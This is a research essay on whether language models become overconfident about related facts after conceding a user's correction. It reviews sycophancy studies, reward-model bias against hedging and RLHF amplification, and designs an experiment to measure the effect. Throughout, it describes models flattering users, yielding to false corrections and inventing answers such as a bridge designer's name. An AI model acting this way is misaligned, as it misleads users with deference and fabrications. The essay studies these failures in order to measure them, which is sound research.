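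On the other hand, the exchange includes the model's error about this bridge, and the model might continue the pattern by getting other facts about the bridge wrong. Nobody has compared the effect of an error that a user corrected with the effect of one that an experimenter deleted from the conversation.

A false correction should be worse than either. If the bridge really opened in 1931, a model that accepts 1934 has added an error about the same subject to the conversation, and that kind of error did the most harm in Chen and colleagues' experiment. True and false corrections could therefore have opposite effects on the accuracy of the next answer, and an average over both might show no effect.

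The correction also adds a turn, so the question about the designer comes later in the conversation. A fair comparison therefore needs a control conversation of the same length.

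## Why might accepting a correction raise confidence?

Explaining the carry-over effect means explaining why a model would be surer of who designed Harnley Bridge after accepting a correction to its date than it would have been without the correction. A habit of sounding sure in every conversation can't explain this difference, because the habit would be present in both cases.

Preference training is the most obvious possible cause. There is good evidence that it rewards models for agreeing with users and for leaving out hedges, but much less evidence that it links these two behaviors.

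### Raters often reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of a reply being chosen, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

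The same researchers challenged five chat assistants by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether raters also favour agreement when the user is wrong. They had a language model score how far each reply in three public datasets of human ratings validated the user's claim. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

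| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with correct factual claims. When the claims were wrong, raters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. Overall, the most common result in every dataset was a tie, with both replies equally agreeable.

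These results weaken the idea that raters simply like flattery, but they suggest another way a model could learn to flatter. If most users who correct a model are right, the replies that agree with them deserve their high ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could still teach the model that agreement in general is rewarded, and it might then accept a false date as readily as a true one. That would explain why the model accepts the correction, but not why it then names the designer so firmly.

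### Hedges cost points

Raters and reward models also seem to score hedged answers lower. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), preference-trained models use more emphatic words than hedges, while models without preference training do the opposite. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. In the human ratings, emphatic wording was slightly more common in the rejected replies, so raters seem to dislike hedges but not particularly favor emphasis. Training on such ratings would turn "I think Thomas Ellery designed it" into "Thomas Ellery designed it" rather than "Ellery definitely designed it".

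Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them with pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. When one answer was right and the other wrong, hedging the right one lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

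The same five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. On questions where a reward model could pick out the right answer without a suggestion, it still favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. But this bias seems to be at least partly separate from the bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by removing a single direction from a reward model's activations, whereas removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. They didn't test whether the bias against hedging grows after the model has agreed with the user.

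Tests can discourage hedging even without human raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance to Ellery having designed the bridge. Naming him earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

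This incentive is the same before and after a correction. If the wrong date lowers the model's confidence in Ellery from 10% to 9%, guessing still scores better on average than not answering. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why a model might ignore its own error as a warning, but not why it would become more confident than before.

### How training magnifies a small preference

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. Suppose two replies about the designer are identical except that one hedges, and raters prefer the assured reply 60 to 40. In a reward model, the difference in reward is usually the natural logarithm of those odds, so the assured reply scores ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher.

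Developers then train the chat model to earn more reward, but they subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that it doesn't change too much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $y$ to conversation $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the assured reply by

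$$e^{\ln(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

If the original model gave the assured reply 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the trained model gives it 87% of the time (odds of about 6.4 to 1). This result depends heavily on both the raters and the penalty, as the table shows for the same starting rate.

| Raters' preference for the assured reply | Share of assured replies, penalty weight 0.1 | Share of assured replies, penalty weight 0.5 |
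|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 14% |
| 60 to 40 | 87% | 20% |

This alone doesn't produce a carry-over effect, because if raters preferred the assured reply 60 to 40 whether or not the user had corrected the date, the model would give it 87% of the time in both conversations. The effect would appear if raters preferred it 55 to 45 in an ordinary conversation and 60 to 40 after the model accepts a correction. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model would then give the assured reply 45% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second, so a five-point difference among raters would become a difference of about 40 points in the model.

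Training on ratings could also magnify a difference already present in the original model. Suppose that model gives the assured reply 2% of the time in an ordinary conversation and 4% of the time after a concession. If raters prefer the assured reply by the same 60 to 40 margin in both cases, training raises those shares to 54% and 71%, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to about 17.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the two replies differ in nothing else raters care about. The last assumption fails if a rater looks Ellery up and finds no such engineer, since that rater would surely mark the reply down. The effect of the penalty weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same weight would give a different result if a developer rescaled them.

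Experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took questions in which the user stated a false belief and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

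Bhattacharjee and colleagues found much weaker amplification in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They trained it on scores from another language model, which followed a written rubric for a value such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers chose 20 values because they were likely to encourage agreement, and compared each rubric with one that favoured the opposite value. Training on the rubrics for those values produced 0.3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than training on their opposites after ten steps, and about 3 points more after 1,000 steps.

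### What would link the concession to the next answer?

Preference training would cause the carry-over effect directly only if raters favoured assured answers more after a concession than at other times. Whether they do is a matter of conjecture. A user who has just caught one mistake may find a hedged answer to the next question especially unhelpful, but a rater who sees that the model got the date wrong could just as easily distrust its unhedged claim about the designer.

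Another conjecture is that raters seldom see the turn after a concession. If so, training would have taught the model no special way to respond in that turn, and it would give the kind of answer that usually earns reward, which is direct and unhedged. As under right-or-wrong grading, its recent mistake would not affect its answer, but nothing would make it more confident than before.

The model may pick up certainty from the user's tone, for example when the user writes "No, it opened in 1934." Bhattacharjee and colleagues list "certainty matching" as a sycophantic behaviour, in which a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants to match the user's. Their main results combine all forms of agreement, so they don't show whether raters reward certainty matching.

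In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) presented 17 models with false or controversial claims worded with varying confidence, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". In ten of the models, a more confident tone significantly reduced how often the model rejected the claim or expressed doubt, by up to 15%. However, the user had made these claims, whereas a user who corrects the date has expressed no view about who designed the bridge.

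Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,600 factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They found that how sure the user sounded was one of the strongest influences on the models' answers, while the user's claimed expertise made little difference. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion from the user raised the average log probability of the answer by 0.076, which makes each token about 8% more probable on average, and a wrong suggestion raised it by 0.062. On the easiest questions, both lowered it slightly.

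The model is overconfident on the questions it is least able to answer. But the user had just typed a possible answer, and a model that repeats words from its input will assign those words a higher probability, whereas a question like "Who designed it?" gives it no name to repeat.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Corrections are often brief, and a model that answers in the same style may leave out its caveats. If so, any brief exchange would have the same effect, even without a correction.

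Some evidence suggests that an earlier conversation can make models more likely to agree with a new claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a long conversation followed by a message containing a doubtful claim. When the conversation revealed a lot about a person's life and views, unwarranted agreement rose by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points compared with no conversation. It rose even when the conversation came from a different person. A conversation of the same length about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The conversations were far longer than a single correction, and the study measured agreement, not confidence in the model's own claims.

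### Updating on what the user said

A model may agree with a user simply because it treats whatever it reads as information, which researchers call *in-context updating*. Shapira and colleagues studied this by giving four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a false claim about the answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. When the user and a trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's.

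The researchers also told the model in some prompts that the user would read its answer, and in others that only an independent fact-checker would. The false claim had about the same influence in both cases. If the models had agreed in order to please the user, the claim should have had less influence when the user wouldn't see the answer. Preference training could still have caused the behaviour, because a habit that once earned high ratings might persist when the user can't see the answer.

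Accepting a correction can justifiably raise a model's confidence in a related claim. If the bridge opened in 1934, for example, Marsh is more likely to have opened it. The model becomes overconfident if it gives the new fact too much weight, for instance by counting the user's date as evidence of its own knowledge. Shapira and colleagues argue that models give a user's unsupported assertions too much weight, but they measured this only for the disputed answer.

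Models differ widely in how often they adopt a suggested correction. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. If excessive updating causes the carry-over effect, models like Sonnet 5 should show more of it.

Models can follow suggestions before any preference training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models built from them. When both were given the questions as plain text, chat training significantly reduced cue-following in four of six model families and slightly increased it in one.

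In chat format, however, most base models can barely answer questions, so they have few right answers to abandon. The comparison therefore makes it seem that chat training causes models to yield. Gupta and colleagues found that about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, with no misleading cues, were enough to make a base model follow cues in a chat as often as a fully fine-tuned one.

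They also followed several models through the last stages of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check rather than replies that raters like, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. The increase is therefore hard to attribute to a preference for agreement, and may have more to do with the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Gupta and colleagues tested mainly multiple-choice questions, and the attention mechanism they identified played only a modest role in free-form answers.

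### Models defer more when they are unsure

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo and colleagues measured how uncertain seven models were before a user challenged them. They asked most of the models each question 100 times and recorded how much the answers varied. Then the user suggested a different, wrong answer.

Models accepted corrections more often on questions where their answers had varied. Averaged across the models, the difference was between 10.6 and 27.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest increase. On economics questions, it accepted corrections 7% of the time when all its answers had agreed and 77% of the time when they hadn't. On two of the four question sets, Olmo 3.1 32B accepted corrections about equally often whether or not its answers had varied.

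This pattern could make the carry-over effect appear where none exists. Suppose a model always reports 85% confidence in its next answer about a bridge. It is right 80% of the time about familiar bridges and 30% of the time about obscure ones. Users make 100 corrections about each kind, and the model accepts 20 about familiar bridges and 60 about obscure ones.

| Conversations | Familiar bridges | Obscure bridges | Accuracy of the next answer | Overconfidence |
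|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepted the correction | 20 | 60 | 42.5% | 42.5 points |
| Model rejected the correction | 80 | 40 | 63.3% | 21.7 points |

The model looks twice as overconfident after accepting a correction because it tends to concede about bridges it knows little about, not because conceding changed anything. Anyone who searched real chat logs for accepted corrections would face the same selection effect.

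Deference could also change the next answer. A user who has just corrected the date seems to know about the bridge, and Guo and colleagues found that models defer more to users who seem expert. If the user then asks, "Which county engineer designed it?", the model may accept the assumption that a county engineer did and invent a name. A neutral question such as "Who designed it?" contains no assumption about the designer for the model to defer to.

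### The pull of text already in the conversation

A model tends to stick to an answer that appears in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing a model its first choice raised its confidence in that choice. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) shows that the answer doesn't have to be the model's own.

Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it answered correctly only some of the time. Ni recorded the model's reasoning and answer, then asked each question again with a note from "another participant" that favoured one option. Some notes only named the option, while others also argued for it. In some versions, the model's earlier reasoning and answer appeared before the note.

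| What the note did | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Bare wrong note overturned a right answer | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong note with an argument overturned a right answer | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Bare correct note fixed a wrong answer | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct note with an argument fixed a wrong answer | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Seeing the earlier answer made the model much less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong. Even without a note, the model changed fewer wrong answers, which accounts for part of the drop in successful corrections. After allowing for this, the bare note still fixed 40 percentage points fewer wrong answers when the earlier answer was visible.

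The same text protected right answers almost exactly as well when Ni presented it as somebody else's solution. So the model seems to keep a worked answer because it is in the conversation, not mainly because the model wrote it. A conclusion without its reasoning gave less protection against an argument than the full reasoning did, and most concessions, such as "You're right, it opened in 1934", include no reasoning. Ni tested only one model.

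We should therefore expect the model to stick to 1934 after accepting the correction. It may also stick to other claims from its first answer, such as which river the bridge crosses. But the conversation doesn't include a designer's name, so this cause wouldn't make the model more confident about the designer. If the model then names Thomas Ellery, the invented name becomes part of the text and may be hard to correct in later turns.

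### Reasons to expect more caution

Conceding could also make a model less confident. Language models learn from human text, and people who have just admitted a mistake often choose their next words more carefully. A model that imitates this caution after writing "I apologise for the error" would hedge more about the designer. This is a conjecture, but it fits a result from Lampinen and colleagues. When they scripted a model's self-criticism, a probe then separated true from false answers less clearly, even on unrelated subjects.

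An apology may be a weak cue, however. If a model apologises almost every time a user objects, as Claude 1.3 did, its apologies are weak evidence that it was wrong. An apologetic manner can also change the wording of an answer without changing its content. The model might only add hedges to a fabrication, as in "I believe the designer was Thomas Ellery, though I'd recommend checking".

Matching the user's certainty could also lower a model's confidence. A user who writes "I think it might have been 1934?" sounds unsure, and a model that copies that tone should become more tentative.

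In the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, telling models whether their earlier answers were right slightly lowered their confidence, which gives some direct support to the idea that correction makes models more cautious. The idea that conceding makes them more confident about related claims relies more on inference from studies of the disputed claim itself. Preference training still explains well why models concede and why they generally hedge too little.

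### What each cause predicts

Each cause should change confidence in the next answer under different conditions. The table compares each conversation with the same one without the correction. It covers only confidence, but a false correction may also increase overconfidence by making the next answer less accurate. Related follow-ups are about the same bridge, and unrelated ones are about a different subject.

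| Possible cause | True and false corrections | Base and preference-trained models | Related and unrelated follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favour assured replies more after a concession | Confidence rises equally after both | Rises only in preference-trained models | Rises on both |
| Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing | No change after either | No change in either, though training on such grades makes models surer overall | No change on either |
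| The model matches the user's certainty | Rises after both if the user sounds sure, falls if the user sounds unsure | Possible in both, stronger in preference-trained models if raters reward it | Changes on both |
| The model updates on the new fact | Rises after both if the model believes the user, but accuracy improves only after true ones | Rises in both | Rises on related questions, mainly where the fact bears on the answer |
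| The model defers more when unsure | No rise after either, unless the next question contains a suggestion | Same in both, if base models also defer more when unsure | Related questions look worse in chat logs because the model knows the subject badly |
| Text already in the conversation pulls the model | Rises equally after both | Rises in both | Rises for related claims already stated, with little change for new ones |
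| An apology cues a cautious manner | Falls after both | Falls in both, if the cue comes from human writing | Falls most on related questions, perhaps slightly on unrelated ones |

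## How would one test for the effect?

A single experiment could separate most of these causes. Several versions of a conversation would end with the same question, such as who designed Harnley Bridge, and differ only in the earlier exchange about the bridge's date. The design below requires about 7,500 short answers per model, so anyone with access to a chat model could run it.

### Choosing the subjects and questions

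A test needs real bridges, ships or novels, each with several facts that someone can look up. Each question should have only one right answer. Otherwise a model could correctly name a second architect and be marked wrong.

For *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 432,562 suitable facts linking 100,015 people, places and things, and checked them all against the public database Wikidata. They left out relations with several equally good answers. They also asked each question in the same words every time, so a change in wording couldn't cause a change in the answer.

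The collection also gives distances between facts. Two facts are one step apart if they mention the same person, place or thing. A bridge's date and its designer are one step apart because both facts mention the bridge, while the date and the designer's birthplace are two steps apart. But facts about who developed two games are also one step apart if the same company developed both. Those aren't neighbouring claims, so among facts one step apart, an experimenter should keep only those about the same subject.

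In that study, the researchers trained models on false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how many other correct answers became wrong. In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the correct answers one step away from the false fact became wrong, as did 75% of those five steps away. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers stored in it, but a correction in a chat doesn't, so these rates don't predict the effects of such a correction.

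Two of the findings are still useful for choosing questions. Answers that appear in many other facts were more likely to go wrong, so an experimenter should use the same mix of well-known and obscure answers at every distance. Errors were also more common for pairs with nearly identical names (64%) than for pairs with dissimilar names (about 35%), so the experimenter should avoid pairs with nearly identical names.

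The corrected fact must not settle the related question or help much with it, which rules out questions such as whether Holt or Marsh opened Harnley Bridge. A person can read each fact with its question and remove the obvious cases. A different model can then answer the remaining questions in new chats, with and without the fact. If the fact improves accuracy, the question belongs in a separate group, because some rise in confidence is warranted.

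A small pilot is worthwhile because the test needs subjects the model gets wrong. When Sadi and colleagues wrote their own questions, they got at most one usable error and had to switch to a public set of obscure questions.

### Six versions of the conversation

In five of the six versions, the user first asks when the bridge opened and when a certain novel came out, and the model gets both dates wrong. It answers 1931 for the bridge, which opened in 1934. The experimenter saves the conversation at that point and continues it in separate copies.

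| Version | What happens before the question about the designer |
|---|---|
| True correction | The user says the bridge opened in 1934, and the model agrees |
| False correction | The user says the bridge opened in 1936, and the model agrees |
| Neutral turn | The user makes a remark of the same length that doesn't judge either date, and the model acknowledges it |
| Agreement | The user says that 1931 is right, and the model acknowledges it |
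| Unrelated correction | The user corrects the novel's date, and the model agrees |
| Fact at the outset | The user's first message states that the bridge opened in 1934 and asks only about the novel, and a neutral turn follows |

Comparing the true and false corrections separately with the neutral turn gives the carry-over effect of each.

Both corrections start from the same wrong date, so they differ only in whether the new date is true. If the user made false corrections only when the model had been right, the experiment would compare bridges whose dates the model initially got right with bridges whose dates it got wrong. Without a false correction, an experimenter could mistake the effect of replacing the date with any other date for a benefit of replacing it with the true one. Sadi and colleagues might have made this mistake if they hadn't also tried a different wrong fact. A separate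 set of questions could test what happens when a user persuades the model to abandon a correct date.

The neutral version leaves the wrong date, 1931, unchallenged, so a true correction could improve the next answer just by fixing that error. The version that states the right date at the outset helps separate this benefit from the effect of conceding, because it contains no wrong date, objection or apology. If the model is more overconfident after the correction than in this version, the true date alone can't be the reason.

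Models readily accept facts stated in a prompt. In a single-turn test by Shapira and colleagues, a true claim raised the log odds of the right answer by 5.91 when it came from the user and by 6.14 when it came from a reliable source. A shift of 5.91 would raise an answer's probability from 10% to about 98%. A model should therefore accept the date about as readily from an opening message as from a correction.

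In the agreement version, the user tells the model that its answer was right. This tests whether a verdict from the user changes the next answer even when the model has nothing to concede. When Tran did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 and its sequence likelihood rose by 0.14, the same changes as when the user asked it to answer again. Tran measured these changes on the question the user had already judged, so approval could still affect the model's answer to the next question.

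Correcting the model on an unrelated subject tests whether the effect is specific to the subject of the correction. If the model becomes as overconfident about a bridge's designer after conceding the date of a novel as it does after conceding a fact about the bridge, the cause is probably a general change in its manner.

The neutral turn should not express approval. The empty exchange in the guessing games by Zhang and colleagues expressed a little, because it confirmed that a hint was valid. A remark such as "I'm collecting notes on several bridges in the county" avoids this.

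A turn's length may matter less than its content. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original reply's word count. On 264 conversations, the average score, on a 0-to-1 scale, rose by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one. Matching lengths is still easy, and counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, is better than counting words because turns with equal word counts can differ greatly in tokens.

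### Should the model write its own concession?

The experimenter can let the model write its own reply to the correction or insert a scripted one, such as "You're right, it opened in 1934." *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversations, calls tests with a fixed transcript *static* and tests in which the model's replies affect later turns *interactive*.

A scripted concession is the same every time, even where the model would have refused to concede. But models may behave differently after words they didn't write. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark in which models call software functions during a conversation, replays correct earlier turns to each model. The paper warns that a model can learn from those turns and then score better than it would in real use.

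Scripted answers can also affect a model's confidence directly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next word and high when it considers many words plausible. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) for those with about 70 billion.

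A large model may therefore become less certain after a scripted concession just because it didn't write the concession. If the neutral version contained the model's own reply, this drop could hide a real carry-over effect. The replies should be scripted in both versions or written by the model in both, and ideally the experimenter would run the test each way. When comparing different kinds of earlier text, Ni similarly measured the effect of advice against the same transcript without the advice.

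In a natural concession, the model might invent a designer before anyone asks about one, as in "You're right, it opened in 1934, to a design by Thomas Ellery". Discarding such conversations would remove some of the behaviour under study, so it is better to count these inventions in every version. Asking for one-sentence replies throughout should make them rarer.

### What to do when the model refuses

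A model that writes its own replies will reject some corrections. Comparing only the conversations in which it accepted the correction with all the neutral ones can produce an apparent effect even if there is none.

In the earlier example of familiar and obscure bridges, the model was overconfident by 42.5 points after accepting a correction. Across neutral copies of all 200 conversations, it would be overconfident by 30 points, so corrections would appear to add 12.5 points of overconfidence even though they had no effect.

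The experimenter can remove this bias by pairing each accepted correction with the neutral copy of the same conversation, which has the same bridge and first answer. Those neutral copies also average 42.5 points, so the difference is zero. This result applies to the bridges on which this model tends to concede, which are mostly obscure. Scripted concessions can show whether it also holds for other bridges.

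The average effect over all corrections, accepted or not, is a useful check. If the model accepts half the corrections, and the effect is 0.08 when it accepts and zero when it refuses, the overall average will be 0.04. Dividing that by the acceptance rate recovers the 0.08, but this method works only if rejected corrections have no effect. That assumption is doubtful, because defending the date could itself make a model surer about the bridge.

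Choosing conversations by their results causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly, replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and let the model continue. Scores rose by 0.148 on average, but a conversation that went badly once will often go better on a second attempt, even without the edit. The gain was 0.085 when the researchers compared edited runs with fresh, unedited ones on a smaller set of conversations with one model. Anyone who finds a striking case of overconfidence after a correction should rerun both versions before drawing conclusions.

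### From a full fix to a bare "wrong"

User feedback ranges from mere complaints to supplying the right answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good replies to difficult requests, planted an error in each and generated three kinds of user feedback along this range. Two models then revised the flawed replies. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

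| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the reply | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the reply is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed feedback helped both models, the smaller one far more. The study measured repairs to the same reply, so it doesn't show how confident the models would have been about a further question.

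For Harnley Bridge, the three grades would be "That's wrong", "The date is wrong" and "It opened in 1934, not 1931". Only the last offers a correction the model can accept. If overconfidence about the designer rises only after that one, an objection alone isn't enough to cause it. Because "That's wrong" doesn't identify the error, it should also make the model doubt its other claims, such as which river the bridge crosses, more than the other two would.

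Each grade needs several wordings, or the result might depend on a single sentence. Tran tested 27 everyday paraphrases. On average, the model went from wrong to right on 2.6% of questions when the message named no answer and on 27.5% when it named the right one.

### Calculating the effect

Let $C_1$ and $A_1$ be the model's mean confidence and accuracy on neighbouring questions after a correction, and $C_0$ and $A_0$ the same figures after a neutral turn. The carry-over effect is:

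$$(C_1 - A_1) - (C_0 - A_0)$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.82 and its accuracy 0.60 after a correction, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 after a neutral turn. Its overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) is 0.22 after the correction and 0.14 after the neutral turn, so the effect is 0.08. Half of this comes from the rise in confidence (0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04) and half from the fall in accuracy (0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04).

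Researchers should report the changes in confidence and accuracy separately, because overconfidence can increase when confidence rises or when accuracy falls, and these are different problems. If confidence and accuracy both rose by 0.04, the effect would be zero because the gap between them would stay the same.

The formula keeps negative values. If a model went from 0.05 underconfident to 0.03 overconfident, counting only overconfidence would give a change of 0.03 instead of the actual 0.08.

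The experimenter should choose one main measure of confidence in advance, because testing four makes a false positive more likely. P(True) is a reasonable choice when the model's probabilities are available. In Tran's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well before and after a user pushed a wrong answer (AUROC 0.85 and 0.86), while sequence likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63. When probabilities are unavailable, stated confidence is the simplest alternative, but it needs a pilot. Tran had to set aside Llama-3-8B's stated confidence because the values clustered at zero.

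Whichever measure of confidence is used, the model should answer the question once, and the experimenter should then measure its confidence in that answer in a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise, asking for a percentage could change the answer.

### How many questions are enough?

The model answers each neighbouring question twice, once after the correction and once after the neutral turn. An answer's score is its confidence if it is wrong, or its confidence minus 1 if it is right. For each question, the experimenter subtracts the neutral score from the correction score. The average of these differences is the carry-over effect.

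The number of pairs depends on how much the differences vary and how small an effect is worth finding. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.5 and we want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.05^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.0025} = 784$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Harshavardhan used 15 questions per model in multi-turn conversations. With 15 pairs, the smallest effect the test would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × 0.5/√15 ≈ 0.36, more than four times the effect in the example above.

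A standard deviation of 0.5 is a plausible guess. We would get it if about a fifth of the answers were right in one version and wrong in the other, which gives a variance of about 0.20, and changes in confidence added another 0.05. Under these assumptions, an experimenter needs about 245 pairs to detect a 0.04 rise in confidence alone, but about 980 to detect a 0.04 fall in accuracy. A small study might therefore detect the change in confidence but miss an equally large change in accuracy.

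Some of the variation is random even when a model runs on its most predictable setting. Li and colleagues ran 60 edits with large effects three times each on that setting, and only 43 had the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) every time. Averaging several answers to each question in each version would reduce this noise.

Questions about the same bridge aren't independent, because a model that misjudges one will often misjudge the others. If the experiment uses $m$ questions per bridge and their differences have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs must grow by a factor of $1 + (m - 1)\rho$. With four questions per bridge and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the experimenter needs about 1,254 pairs, or 314 bridges. The six versions then require 314 × 4 × 6 = 7,536 answers.

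With a correlation of 0.2, the experiment needs at least 0.2 × 784 ≈ 157 bridges, however many questions it includes about each. To get an accurate margin of error, the analysis can repeatedly draw random samples of bridges, keeping each bridge's questions together, as Li and colleagues did with whole conversations.

### Scoring free-text answers

An answer to "Who designed it?" may contain a name, a hedge, an admission of ignorance or several further claims. Scorers should see only the question and the answer, with any opening apology removed because it would reveal that the user had corrected the model.

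A program that grades answers by searching for the right name is a good start, but it makes mistakes. Tran's would give credit to "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer was Hopper. Tran also tried a language model as judge, but it failed a reliability test Tran had set in advance. Two people then labelled a sample of 300 answers without knowing where each came from, and agreed on 253 of the 272 clear cases.

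Judge models seem particularly unreliable when they have to choose the better of two replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected cases from real conversations in which the model fixed the problem only when it had the user's feedback. The judge preferred the fixed reply in 34% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. On planted errors, the same judge agreed well with people when it only had to check whether the reply followed a given description of the right fix (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement was much weaker on real feedback, at 0.24. A judge for the bridge experiment should therefore have the reference answer, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

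The experimenter should report how often the model abstains as a separate result, because abstaining less can lower a model's accuracy on the questions it answers even if its knowledge is unchanged. Suppose that after a neutral turn a model answers 80 of 100 questions, 56 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 20. After a correction it answers all 100 and still gets 56 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has fallen from 70% to 56%. The experimenter should also use a separate copy of the conversation to ask for the model's best guess on every question and its confidence in that guess, so that the two conditions can be compared over the same 100 questions.

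The main question shouldn't invite the model to abstain, because frequent abstentions would leave few answers to compare. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B that option, the model abstained on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly.

Hedging is easiest to score as present or absent for each claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) used a language model to find hedges and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate category. A hand check of 300 examples showed that the model had found every hedge and that 97% of what it marked was hedging.

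Finer distinctions between hedges are less reliable. Liu and Cohan estimated how sure 13 models were when they used each phrase by checking how often the models' other sampled answers contradicted the claim. For GPT-5, estimates from one set of questions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions of the same kind, but by 0.26 on questions of a different kind. The ranking of Qwen3-32B's phrases seemed consistent across tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. An experimenter who assigned a fixed percentage to "probably" could therefore mistake a change of topic for a change in confidence.

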